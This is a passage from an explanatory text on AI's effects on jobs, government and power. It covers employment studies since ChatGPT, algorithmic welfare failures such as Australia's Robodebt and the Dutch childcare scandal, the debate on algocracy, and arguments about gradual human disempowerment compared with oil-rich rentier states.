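Harari took his numbers from a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, which estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They asked machine learning experts to judge 70 occupations by hand, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. They estimated how many jobs employers could automate, but did not forecast how many would disappear.

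In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that machines replace tasks and that people in the same occupation do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but Arntz and her colleagues found in surveys of workers that only about a quarter of these clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Using this method, they estimated that about 9% of jobs in 21 rich countries were at high risk. Both estimates depend on what people thought computers could not do in the mid-2010s, and language models have since taken on some of the creative and conversational tasks that looked safe then.

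Economists who doubt forecasts like Harari's often cite bank tellers. Cash machines spread across the United States from the 1970s, yet the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. But customers then moved to banking by phone, and the number of tellers fell by about a third in little more than ten years.

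### Jobs after ChatGPT

Researchers have had usable data on AI and employment only since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Up to early 2026, most of that data counted against the view that ordinary people's work no longer had economic value. American unemployment was a little under 4.5% in the first months of that year. Economists at Yale's Budget Lab have tracked the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release and found that it was not changing much faster than it had when offices adopted computers and the internet.

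Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations, including accountants, teachers and programmers, to official records of their pay and hours. Most of the workers' employers encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard found that two years after ChatGPT appeared, the average effect of chatbots on pay and hours was close to zero, and they ruled out an average effect larger than one or two per cent.

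People starting their careers have fared worse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the largest American payroll company to compare occupations that AI can affect a great deal, such as programming and customer service, with occupations that it hardly affects. After accounting for how well each firm was doing, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The losses were largest where people used AI to do a task for them instead of helping them do it.

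Rising interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic also hurt young programmers in those years, so AI may account for only part of the difference. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, measured exposure to AI by how people actually used Anthropic's Claude models at work. They found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the most exposed occupations, but some signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into those occupations. Anthropic sells the technology, but the finding about young workers agrees with the payroll study.

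The unemployment rate is also an imperfect test of Wiener's argument, because that argument was about the price of labour. The Bolton weavers had work for years while their pay collapsed, and a person who never gets a first job in one field may take a worse-paid job in another. The Danish pay records are therefore stronger evidence against him than any count of the unemployed, at least for people who already had jobs. But all these figures come from workplaces that used much weaker models than those of late 2026, and employers usually take several years to reorganise work around a new machine.

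Measured by the wage table, machines had become cheap for some kinds of work by 2026 but not for others. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by almost a fifth between its peak in late 2022 and the summer of 2025, while employers took on more health aides of that age.

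## Algorithms in government offices (2015–2026)

By the mid-2010s, benefits offices in several rich countries were using software to decide which claimants to investigate and how much to demand back. This is algorithmic administration, the use of software to decide, entirely or largely, what an office does to a person. Most of these systems did one narrow job, such as comparing two sets of records, and were far more limited than the governing machine Dubarle had imagined. The best-documented failure happened in Australia, and its arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand.

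### How Robodebt found debts that did not exist

Australians on unemployment benefit report their earnings every two weeks, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office has only what employers report, often a single figure for the whole year. The Department of Human Services already compared the two records every year to find people who might have under-reported their earnings. In 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, it began to treat a mismatch as grounds for claiming a debt unless the person could explain it.

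The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The department took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared each share with what the person had reported. If the share was higher, the person had to show they had not under-reported. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. While on benefits, she truthfully reports earning nothing. Her income for the year is $26,000, so averaging counts her as earning $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work.

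In March 2018 a single adult without children could receive $545.80 a fortnight in Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit, according to Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments* (2018). Under the income test in YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* (2017), the first $104 earned in a fortnight did not affect the payment, each dollar between $104 and $254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above that reduced it by 60 cents. Earnings of $1,000 therefore cut the payment by 0.5 × 150 + 0.6 × 746 = $522.60.

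| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $545.80 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she seems to deserve | – | $23.20 |
| False overpayment | – | $522.60 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to $6,793.80, or 96% of the benefit she received. The department could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to $7,473. She would then owe more than the office had ever paid her. (The example ignores Working Credit, a rule that lets some people keep more of their benefit when they start earning.)

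Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but few people on benefits do. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the government's data, reported on Austaxpolicy that only about 5% of Newstart recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. Since 1980, Australian governments had changed the law more than 20 times to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work. People who took such work were especially likely to receive a false debt.

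Before Robodebt, officials checked about 20,000 of these discrepancies a year. They could ask employers for payslips, and they seldom used averaging, usually when the person agreed that it matched their real income. The new scheme started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. People now had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, though nobody had told them to keep the records.

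### What ministers and officials knew

A new government set up a royal commission in 2022, and Commissioner Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) shows that officials had good evidence against averaging before the scheme began. In 2014 the department found that just over 95% of the debts it had calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out manually. That year, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that such debts might not be consistent with the law.

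The officials then removed the references to averaging from the proposal for Cabinet. The final version stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed". The Commission concluded that Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He had been told in an earlier document that the plan needed new legislation, and he did not ask why the later one said otherwise. The Commission also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew that the proposal was misleading and stayed silent.

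By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many complaints from people with false debts. The minister then in charge, Alan Tudge, used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Commission called an abuse of power. Both departments deceived the Ombudsman, the independent official who investigates complaints about government. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled against a debt based on averaging. The department's staff noted no grounds for an appeal, but the department kept using the method in other cases. The government stopped basing debts only on averages in November 2019, after its top legal adviser told it the practice was unlawful.

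The government had expected the scheme to save $4.77 billion, but it saved about $406 million and cost $971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of $565 million. The government also repaid $746 million to some 381,000 people and cancelled $1.75 billion in debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved $475 million in compensation, in addition to about $112 million paid in 2022 (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*). SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the new compensation.

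The worst of the harm was loss of life. Two mothers told the Commission about sons who had killed themselves after being pursued under the scheme, and the Commission was confident that there had been other such deaths.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading officials at the other department in 2015 and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Morrison, Campbell and two other officials of corruption. Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on this evidence, because their key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal court. Clearing Morrison is consistent with the royal commission's criticism of him, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

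### What the software added

The averaging method was wrong and unlawful whether a person or a computer did the division. Dividing $26,000 by 26 does not require a computer, and the department used staff to run the process from July 2015, a year before the online system was ready. Averaging increased dramatically even then.

The software made the error easy to repeat. It removed the official who might have phoned an employer, and it generated most of the orders that took money from people's tax refunds and bank accounts. A whistleblower said that staff were not allowed to check its results against evidence the person had already supplied. In early 2017 Tudge added a manual step before averaging, but this did little good because staff still had to apply the same rule, and the false debts continued for almost three more years.

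Most of the blame therefore lies with the people who chose and protected the rule. The software let them apply it to hundreds of thousands of people. The savings target mattered more than either claim about calculation might suggest. Managers measured success by reviews finished and money saved, neither of which showed whether a debt was real. This is a simple form of subordination, though the calculation left out the law as well as kindness.

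The scheme also came close to treating people as a burden. The Commission found that fraud was minuscule, although ministers had given the public a different impression, and it urged politicians to stop talking of "taxpayer versus welfare recipient". The woman in the example is both a taxpayer and a welfare recipient within a single year. This seems to be common. By Whiteford's figures, about 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of the 2015–16 financial year, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point during the year.

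### Dutch parents and a secret risk model

In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over their childcare benefit, mostly between 2005 and 2019. Many had made small paperwork mistakes, and the office demanded the whole year's benefit back. For example, if a family spent €10,000 on childcare, the state might have paid 80% of it, or €8,000. If the parents could document only €9,500, they were entitled to €7,600 and had received €400 too much. The office would demand all €8,000 back.

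Families lost their homes and savings, and the authorities took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, though nobody can say how many would have stayed at home otherwise. A parliamentary committee called its report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020). The government resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office.

In 2013, the Dutch tax office began using a model trained on past cases to give each application a risk score. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores but were not told why the scores were high. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that not having Dutch nationality raised the score, and the Dutch data protection authority found the office's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

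The model thus helped to choose the victims and made foreign parents more likely to be among them. The harm that followed came from a rule older than the model, which made a family repay everything after one mistake. A fair method of choosing families to investigate would therefore still have ruined families, though different ones. Parliament had demanded a tougher line in 2013, after a gang brought Bulgarians to the country to claim benefits. The country's highest administrative court upheld the rule for years, then reversed its position in October 2019 and held that the law had always allowed smaller repayments.

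SyRI, a separate Dutch system, combined records on matters such as work, taxes, debts and housing to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Cities used it in poorer neighbourhoods, and the government kept the model secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to it. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may fight fraud with new technology, but the secrecy prevented them from checking how SyRI worked. They found a risk of discrimination that they could not rule out, although some later accounts say they found actual discrimination.

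The harm from SyRI is harder to show than the harm from the childcare scandal, because a flag led only to an investigation, and the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that the system had uncovered no new cases of fraud. The fault was mostly in the legislation, which let the state combine large amounts of data about people it had no reason to suspect and did not require it to explain how.

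Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to examine more closely. The city left out nationality, consulted welfare recipients and tested for bias. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the project in 2025. The first version wrongly flagged immigrants more often than other people. The developers corrected for this, but in a live trial in 2023 the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often instead. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did without being better at finding problems. The city abandoned it. Amsterdam had set out in advance what would count as failure, and its officials, unlike Australia's, were willing to act on the result.

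### DOGE and a minister made of software

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which Elon Musk led in practice until May. Its staff used AI to decide quickly what to cut. *ProPublica* obtained the code of a tool that a DOGE engineer had written to label Department of Veterans Affairs contracts "munchable" if they could be cancelled. The tool gave a language model only about the first 10,000 characters of each document, and the model listed more than a thousand contracts as worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer admitted there had been mistakes and said nobody should simply follow the tool's recommendations.

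According to court documents from a lawsuit by scholarly societies, DOGE staff gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each had anything to do with diversity, equity and inclusion. They told it to begin its answer with yes or no and use fewer than 120 characters. The government cancelled more than 1,400 of the agency's grants.

The models made errors in both cases, but people had already decided to cut and wanted a list of what to cut. A person who read only a tenth of a contract would also misjudge it. The software let a small group from outside the agencies act without the civil servants who knew what the contracts were for. This fits the first of the three possible judges, a ruling group with a tool, better than Robodebt does.

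Several commentators have connected DOGE with Technocracy Inc., the engineers' movement of the 1930s, through Musk's grandfather. Joshua Haldeman, a chiropractor in Saskatchewan, was a leader of the movement's Canadian branch, which the government banned in 1940. DOGE and the technocrats shared a belief that engineers can run a government better than politicians. But the technocrats wanted to abolish money and give every adult an equal income, whereas DOGE measured its success in dollars. Unlike Musk, who received his power from an elected president, the technocrats never held any. Haldeman died when Musk was two, so the family connection proves very little about his influence on Musk.

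In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant with the face and voice of an actress, as the minister for public procurement. He said it would make the award of government contracts completely free of corruption. Diella had begun that January by guiding people to official documents on the state's website. The national information agency had developed it with Microsoft.

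The decree appointing the cabinet gave Rama responsibility for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella, so its decisions are legally his. In the months after the announcement, the government published no contract award that it could show Diella had decided. Even if a system compared bids flawlessly, officials would still write the requirements, and they could write them to favor a particular firm. In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors had the head of the agency that built Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

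In January 2026 Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance, including some knee operations and nerve stimulators, but a qualified clinician must make any decision to refuse. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves on care it considers wasteful, adjusted for the quality of their work. The trial has a weakness similar to Robodebt's, because a wrongful refusal counts as a saving until somebody appeals.

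### Good decisions that nobody can follow

All of these systems were crude or served a questionable purpose. Better software and better ministers might correct those faults, but the Irish philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that a problem would remain even if the decisions were good. By "algocracy" he meant rule by algorithms that leaves people little room to take part in public decisions or understand them.

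Danaher adapted an argument about rule by the wise that the philosopher David Estlund had examined. Its premises are that some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and that some people are better at finding the good ones. It seems to follow that these people should rule. Estlund accepted both premises but rejected the conclusion, because a government needs a justification that everyone subject to it could reasonably accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who is wise. Danaher thought algorithms revived the threat of such rule, because a system with an excellent record is harder to reject than a person who claims to be wise, even though citizens may have no idea why it decides as it does.

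Human review, the obvious remedy, makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer can tell which of the system's answers are likely to be wrong. For that, she usually needs to understand something about how the system reached them. Suppose the system is right in 90% of cases and the reviewer in 80%, on yes-or-no questions. If she overrules the system whenever she disagrees, the office will be right 80% of the time, the same as if it had no system. If she never overrules it, the office will be right 90% of the time, but her review will have no effect.

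Danaher distinguished hidden decisions, whose method someone keeps secret, from opaque ones, whose method people could not follow even if they saw it. SyRI was hidden. Robodebt was hidden from Cabinet, but its method can be stated in one sentence, and thousands of recipients worked out what was wrong with it. Opacity in programs, which Weizenbaum had worried about in 1976, was not the main fault in any of the cases above. None of them is a full algocracy in Danaher's sense either, because their decisions were not especially good.

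The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek review. These measures help when a system's rules are hidden, but they would help much less with a large neural network, because experts could read its published code and still learn almost nothing about why it refused a particular person. Danaher's argument therefore becomes more important as governments move from simple rules to more capable models.

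### A tax system with one goal

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, also ask what would go wrong if the technology worked. They build on Weber's account of offices that replace custom and personal judgement with calculation. In their thought experiment, a country agrees that it wants less economic inequality and uses an AI system to find the tax policy that achieves it.

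The government first defines the goal, perhaps with the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income. It also decides what the system may change, such as tax rates and exemptions, and which data it may use. The system then tries different taxes on different people, measures how they respond and keeps adjusting the policy. Economists and computer scientists have tested parts of this idea in simulations.

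Mökander and Schroeder find three tensions in the plan:

- The single goal crowds out competing values, such as people's freedom to dispose of their own money.
- Citizens who once paid tax out of a sense of duty to one another become a source of revenue for the system to manage.
- The system learns how to change people's attitudes as well as their taxes, so it begins to shape the goals that it was supposed to serve.

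An invented example shows how badly the crowding out could go. Three people have incomes of 10, 20 and 30, which gives a Gini index of about 0.22. A policy that left each of them with 5 would lower the index to 0, or perfect equality, but make everyone poorer. Mökander and Schroeder mention this danger and suggest preventing it with a limit, such as a rule that protects the worst off. However, someone has to think of every such limit beforehand or notice in time that it is missing.

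They also see an advantage in the government having to write down the system's goal. Voters can then argue about whether that goal should be equality, even if they don't understand how the system works. This is a fair point against the fear that computers always hide political choices, though Robodebt shows its limits. The savings target was in the published budget, but officials concealed the method, so the explicit goal did not protect anyone.

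The thought experiment assumes a political agreement that Mökander and Schroeder call highly unlikely. A real parliament would give the system several goals and have to state how much of one to give up for another. Parties that now vote for the same budget for different reasons might be unable to agree on these trade-offs. The crowding out is therefore most likely where one ministry controls the system and has a simple target of its own.

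### The artificial state

The historian Jill Lepore is more concerned with who owns such systems than with how they calculate. She introduced the idea of the "artificial state" in a *New Yorker* article in 2024 and developed it in her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026) reports her description of a public order that runs "not by the consent of people but by machines that are making decisions", with corporations controlling the machines. She thinks companies are still building this state.

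In her account, private networks gradually take over public tasks. People get news and election information through a few companies, campaigns sort voters into segments, and citizens ask a chatbot for political advice instead of talking to neighbours or representatives. She has called the result the "factory farming of public life". She also rejects the claim that this is inevitable, which she thinks helps the companies avoid regulation.

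Lepore names a ruling group, which makes her argument easier to test than most warnings about "the computer". DOGE gives it some support, since the owner of several technology companies gained influence over the agencies that regulate them. Medicare's contractors also fit the argument, to a lesser degree. The two worst cases, Robodebt and the Dutch childcare rules, do not fit it, because public officials designed them and elected politicians pressed for them. A consulting firm's critical review of Robodebt had no effect because the department never took delivery of it. An account centred on corporate power would miss most of what happened to the families affected.

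### Why offices still have people in them

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject much of this debate in *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. In the subtitle, they deny that artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They think predictions of all-powerful AI owe more to 1990s science fiction than to the study of institutions.

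Farrell and Shalizi argue that a large language model is a social technology that, like markets and bureaucracies, reorganises relations among people. A model's answer draws on the writing of a great many people, even though the person asking seems to be dealing only with a machine. On this view, an office that adopts a model changes how its officials, its citizens and the people who wrote those texts affect one another, but does not replace them with a new kind of ruler. Farrell and Shalizi expect imperfect technology to collide with imperfect institutions in ways that nobody can predict but researchers can study as they happen.

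The cases above support this claim. Australia planned Robodebt as an online process with almost no staff, but the website failed so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries. In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider a computed risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only a little and that judges gradually returned to their old habits within a few years.

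This evidence is a weaker guide to the future, because software in 2016 could not hold a conversation with an upset claimant and software in 2026 can. Farrell and Shalizi's remark that language models produce text that only "loosely" approximates human reasoning also understates what the models of 2026 can do. Their main point still holds for stronger models, since somebody would have to set the purpose of a highly automated office and answer for it. But human involvement is little reassurance by itself, since Robodebt had ministers, lawyers and thousands of staff, and the few who objected could not stop it.

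### When a rule is better than an official

Many officials are neither wise nor patient, though critics often compare these systems with an official who is both. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences between the applicants' stories cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, so which judge heard a case may have decided whether the applicant stayed in the country.

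Simple formulas also tend to predict at least as well as experts. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues compared the two in 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues examined bail in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a model on past cases and estimated that using it could have cut the jail population by up to 42% without increasing missed court dates. The judges were jailing many low-risk people and releasing some of the highest-risk defendants. The 42% figure comes from a simulation, and a judge may have had good reasons that the model left out, such as a defendant's job or children, though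 those reasons would have to be very strong to justify the extra time in jail.

In *Rule by Automation* (2022), the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram go further, arguing that automated decisions make people freer and more equal because nobody has to depend on an official's arbitrary will. Mökander and Schroeder agree up to a point, but add that uneven enforcement has always softened bad laws. An official who overlooks a missing receipt is acting arbitrarily, but more leniency of this kind would have helped the Dutch parents.

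Discretion therefore protects people from bad rules but endangers them when the rule is good. Another advantage of rules is that one legal challenge can correct a mistake for everyone. An asylum seeker who draws a harsh judge has to appeal alone, and winning does not help the next applicant. Robodebt used the same faulty method for everyone, so when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government had to admit that the method was unlawful, and it later refunded hundreds of thousands of people who had never gone to court.

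## Whether institutions that no longer need people will still serve them (2025–2026)

The Australians wronged by Robodebt could sue and vote, and their country still needed them because many worked and paid tax between periods on benefits. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI could end the dependence of states, markets and cultures on people. They used the term "gradual disempowerment" for the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the work that institutions depend on.

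### How the argument runs

The argument starts from the claim that large institutions serve people fairly well, though not perfectly or always justly. People steer them on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people, and this need puts pressure on institutions to serve them even when nobody is trying to steer. Kulveit and colleagues think this pressure is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

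| Institution | What it has needed from people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, and the spending that wages pay for | Firms use machines and sell more to other automated firms |
| State | Taxes, soldiers and officials | AI companies pay the taxes, and machines guard and administer |
| Culture | People to make ideas, pass them on and live by them | Machines make ideas and pass them to one another |

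An invented example shows how the pressure on a state could weaken. Schooling a child costs the state 100,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by 600,000, of which the state collects 30% in tax. It gets back 180,000, so even a government that cared only about money would build schools. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to 200,000, the state gets back only 60,000 and loses 40,000 on each child. It may keep paying because parents vote or because ministers care about children, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

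The claim about culture is less familiar. A belief that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If machines can keep a belief in circulation, it can survive even if it ruins its followers or has none.

Firms and states would adopt AI even if the people in charge preferred human workers, because their rivals would otherwise produce more cheaply or fight better. Ellul had said much the same about efficient methods in general. Kulveit and colleagues add that people will stop training for work that a machine may soon do, which increases the machine's advantage over human workers before the machine is in use.

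Losses in one area would then speed up losses in the others. A company that replaces its workers grows richer and can spend more on lobbying against rules that would slow it down. Some remedies only move the problem from one area to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but people who used to fund the state now depend on its payments, which reduces their economic influence over the government and increases its influence over them.

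People could lose power even if no machine seeks it, with each AI system doing exactly what its owner asks while owners, ministers and customers respond to ordinary incentives. People might end up rich but without influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, as Moravec had feared, until people cannot afford necessities.

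### Duvenaud's "meddlesome parasites"

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, put the argument more bluntly in an interview with 80,000 Hours. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He thinks Western states have treated people well for two or three hundred years because freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth. Once machines produce the growth, he argued, the governments and companies that most want it will see people as "meddlesome parasites" who demand a large share of the output and add nothing.

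Duvenaud expects a comfortable period first, with cheap goods and luxury apartments. The danger comes after the machine economy has doubled many times and some basic resource runs short. A family living on an acre of land might then seem "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support perhaps millions of virtual beings whom others considered more deserving. He compares this to property taxes, which already push old people out of houses larger than they need. Kaczynski imagined an elite that found the masses useless, but in Duvenaud's scenario others also judge people less deserving of the space they occupy.

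He also expects politics to become harsher well before that. People without wages could get ahead only by persuading the government to pay their group more, so many would become full-time activists, and governments would look for ways to reduce their power.

Alaska offers a mild test of this prediction. Oil paid for most of the state's government for decades, the legislature abolished the income tax in 1980, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend from the state's oil fund. The governor halved the dividend in 2016, and politicians have fought over its size ever since, often weighing it against school funding. These fights fit what Duvenaud expects, but Alaskans have kept both the dividend and the vote, though the federal constitution would not let the state abolish elections.

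Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports in a summary that Duvenaud sees a 70–80% probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a similar danger, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but calls it a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences. No economy has ever been able to do without people, so neither view rests on a record of similar cases.

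### Income from AI and income from oil

Some governments, however, have had a large income that did not depend on their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) bases its argument on these rentier states, whose income comes mainly from payments for a natural resource, usually oil. Many such countries have stayed poor or badly governed, a pattern economists and political scientists call the "resource curse".

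Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money through taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power through votes or revolt. Oil removes most of the financial reason. AI would do so more thoroughly, because an oil state still needs people to run the wells, the army and the ministries, and its owners have some reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out.

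*The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty.

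Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a long rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar, and he spent oil money on schools and clinics partly to keep his subjects loyal, even though he did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine answer that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove rulers' fear of revolt too. If so, the danger comes from people losing both their economic leverage and their ability to threaten revolt. If they lost only their jobs, their government might still provide for them, as Oman's did.

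### What oil did to democracy

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed each country over time, with data going back as far as 1800, to test whether it became less democratic as it earned more from its resources. They found no such "resource curse". They tracked individual countries because comparing oil states with other states proves little, since countries like Saudi Arabia and Denmark differed long before anyone struck oil.

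Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They pointed out that no country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918. Foreign companies then kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it.

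Both findings can be right, because the oil began to matter when governments received the money. In the United States, private companies earn the income from AI, much as foreign companies once did from Gulf oil. If AI follows the same pattern, the state's own incentives would change only once it depended on that income, through taxes or ownership.

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores followed the general trend among these countries. Fifteen years after the peak, the scores were about 9 points above that trend on a 100-point scale, and about 13 points above it in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, while electoral competition and protests for democracy increased.

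This is good evidence that rulers become more accountable when they lose income that does not come from taxpayers. The year of a peak is hard to foresee, so politicians probably did not prepare for it, but another event at the same time could have caused the change. Even after the change, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

Established democracies have fared better after oil discoveries. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) examines 12 countries after new discoveries began to decline. It compares each with a weighted mix of countries that had developed similarly until then but had no such oil shock. On average, democracy ended up 8% lower than in the comparison, but India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. The University of Sussex reports a similar result from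 a study of 1,255 leaders between 1950 and 2010, in which big oil discoveries protected leaders from losing office only where democracy was weak.

Norway is the best-known counterexample to the resource curse. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for more than sixty years when it struck oil in 1969. The state gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and has saved enough of it to hold more than $300,000 for each citizen. Guyana, which began pumping oil in 2019 with much weaker institutions, may be another. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics as the resource curse theory predicts, though the country has been producing oil for only a few years.

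Some researchers doubt that a general resource curse exists. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may even have helped democracy last in other regions. They note that Latin American oil producers became democratic from the 1980s while those in the Middle East stayed autocratic. If they are right, the oil comparison is weak evidence about most of the countries developing AI.

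The Gulf monarchies do not fit the idea that states serve the people they need. In Qatar, foreigners do more than nine tenths of the work, but they cannot vote and have few protections. Citizens receive free health care, free schooling and well-paid government jobs, though the economy could largely do without their labour. American cotton planters also needed the people they enslaved, and did not serve their interests. Being needed gives workers leverage only if they can withhold their work, and citizenship can protect people whose work the economy hardly needs.

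The oil studies support a narrower claim than Drago and Laine's. Income that does not depend on taxpayers helps autocrats stay in power, but it has seldom led an established democracy to abandon its citizens. The studies do not test the extreme case of a state that needs nothing from its people, because Norwegians still work and provide most of the state's revenue.

### Children, pensioners and people who will never work

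Democracies already spend a great deal on people who produce little, such as pensioners and children. This spending fits fairly well with the theory that institutions serve people because they need them, since pensioners can vote and most children will one day work and pay tax.

People who will never work are a harder test. A 1975 American law gave every disabled child the right to a free public education. A New Hampshire school district refused to teach a boy known as Timothy W., arguing that he was too severely disabled to benefit. Nobody expected him to repay the cost of his education in taxes, but in 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that he did not have to show he could benefit, because the law covered every disabled child.

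The case shows that a state can serve people it has no use for. But the people who campaigned for the 1975 law were mostly parents who worked, voted and could sue, and taxes on other people's work paid for the schools. A country where almost nobody worked would have no working majority to speak for the rest, and no democracy has been in that position. The case is therefore a strong objection to the claim that useless people always lose support, but a weaker one to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which concerns what happens when nearly everyone is in Timothy's position.

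Rights can also outlast the need that produced them. Americans lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, largely because the government was drafting eighteen-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. The draft ended two years later, and eighteen-year-olds kept the vote. Saint-Simon's nobles did lose their privileges after muskets made them unnecessary, but that took centuries, and a rising class had much to gain by taking the privileges away.

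### What owners and voters would keep

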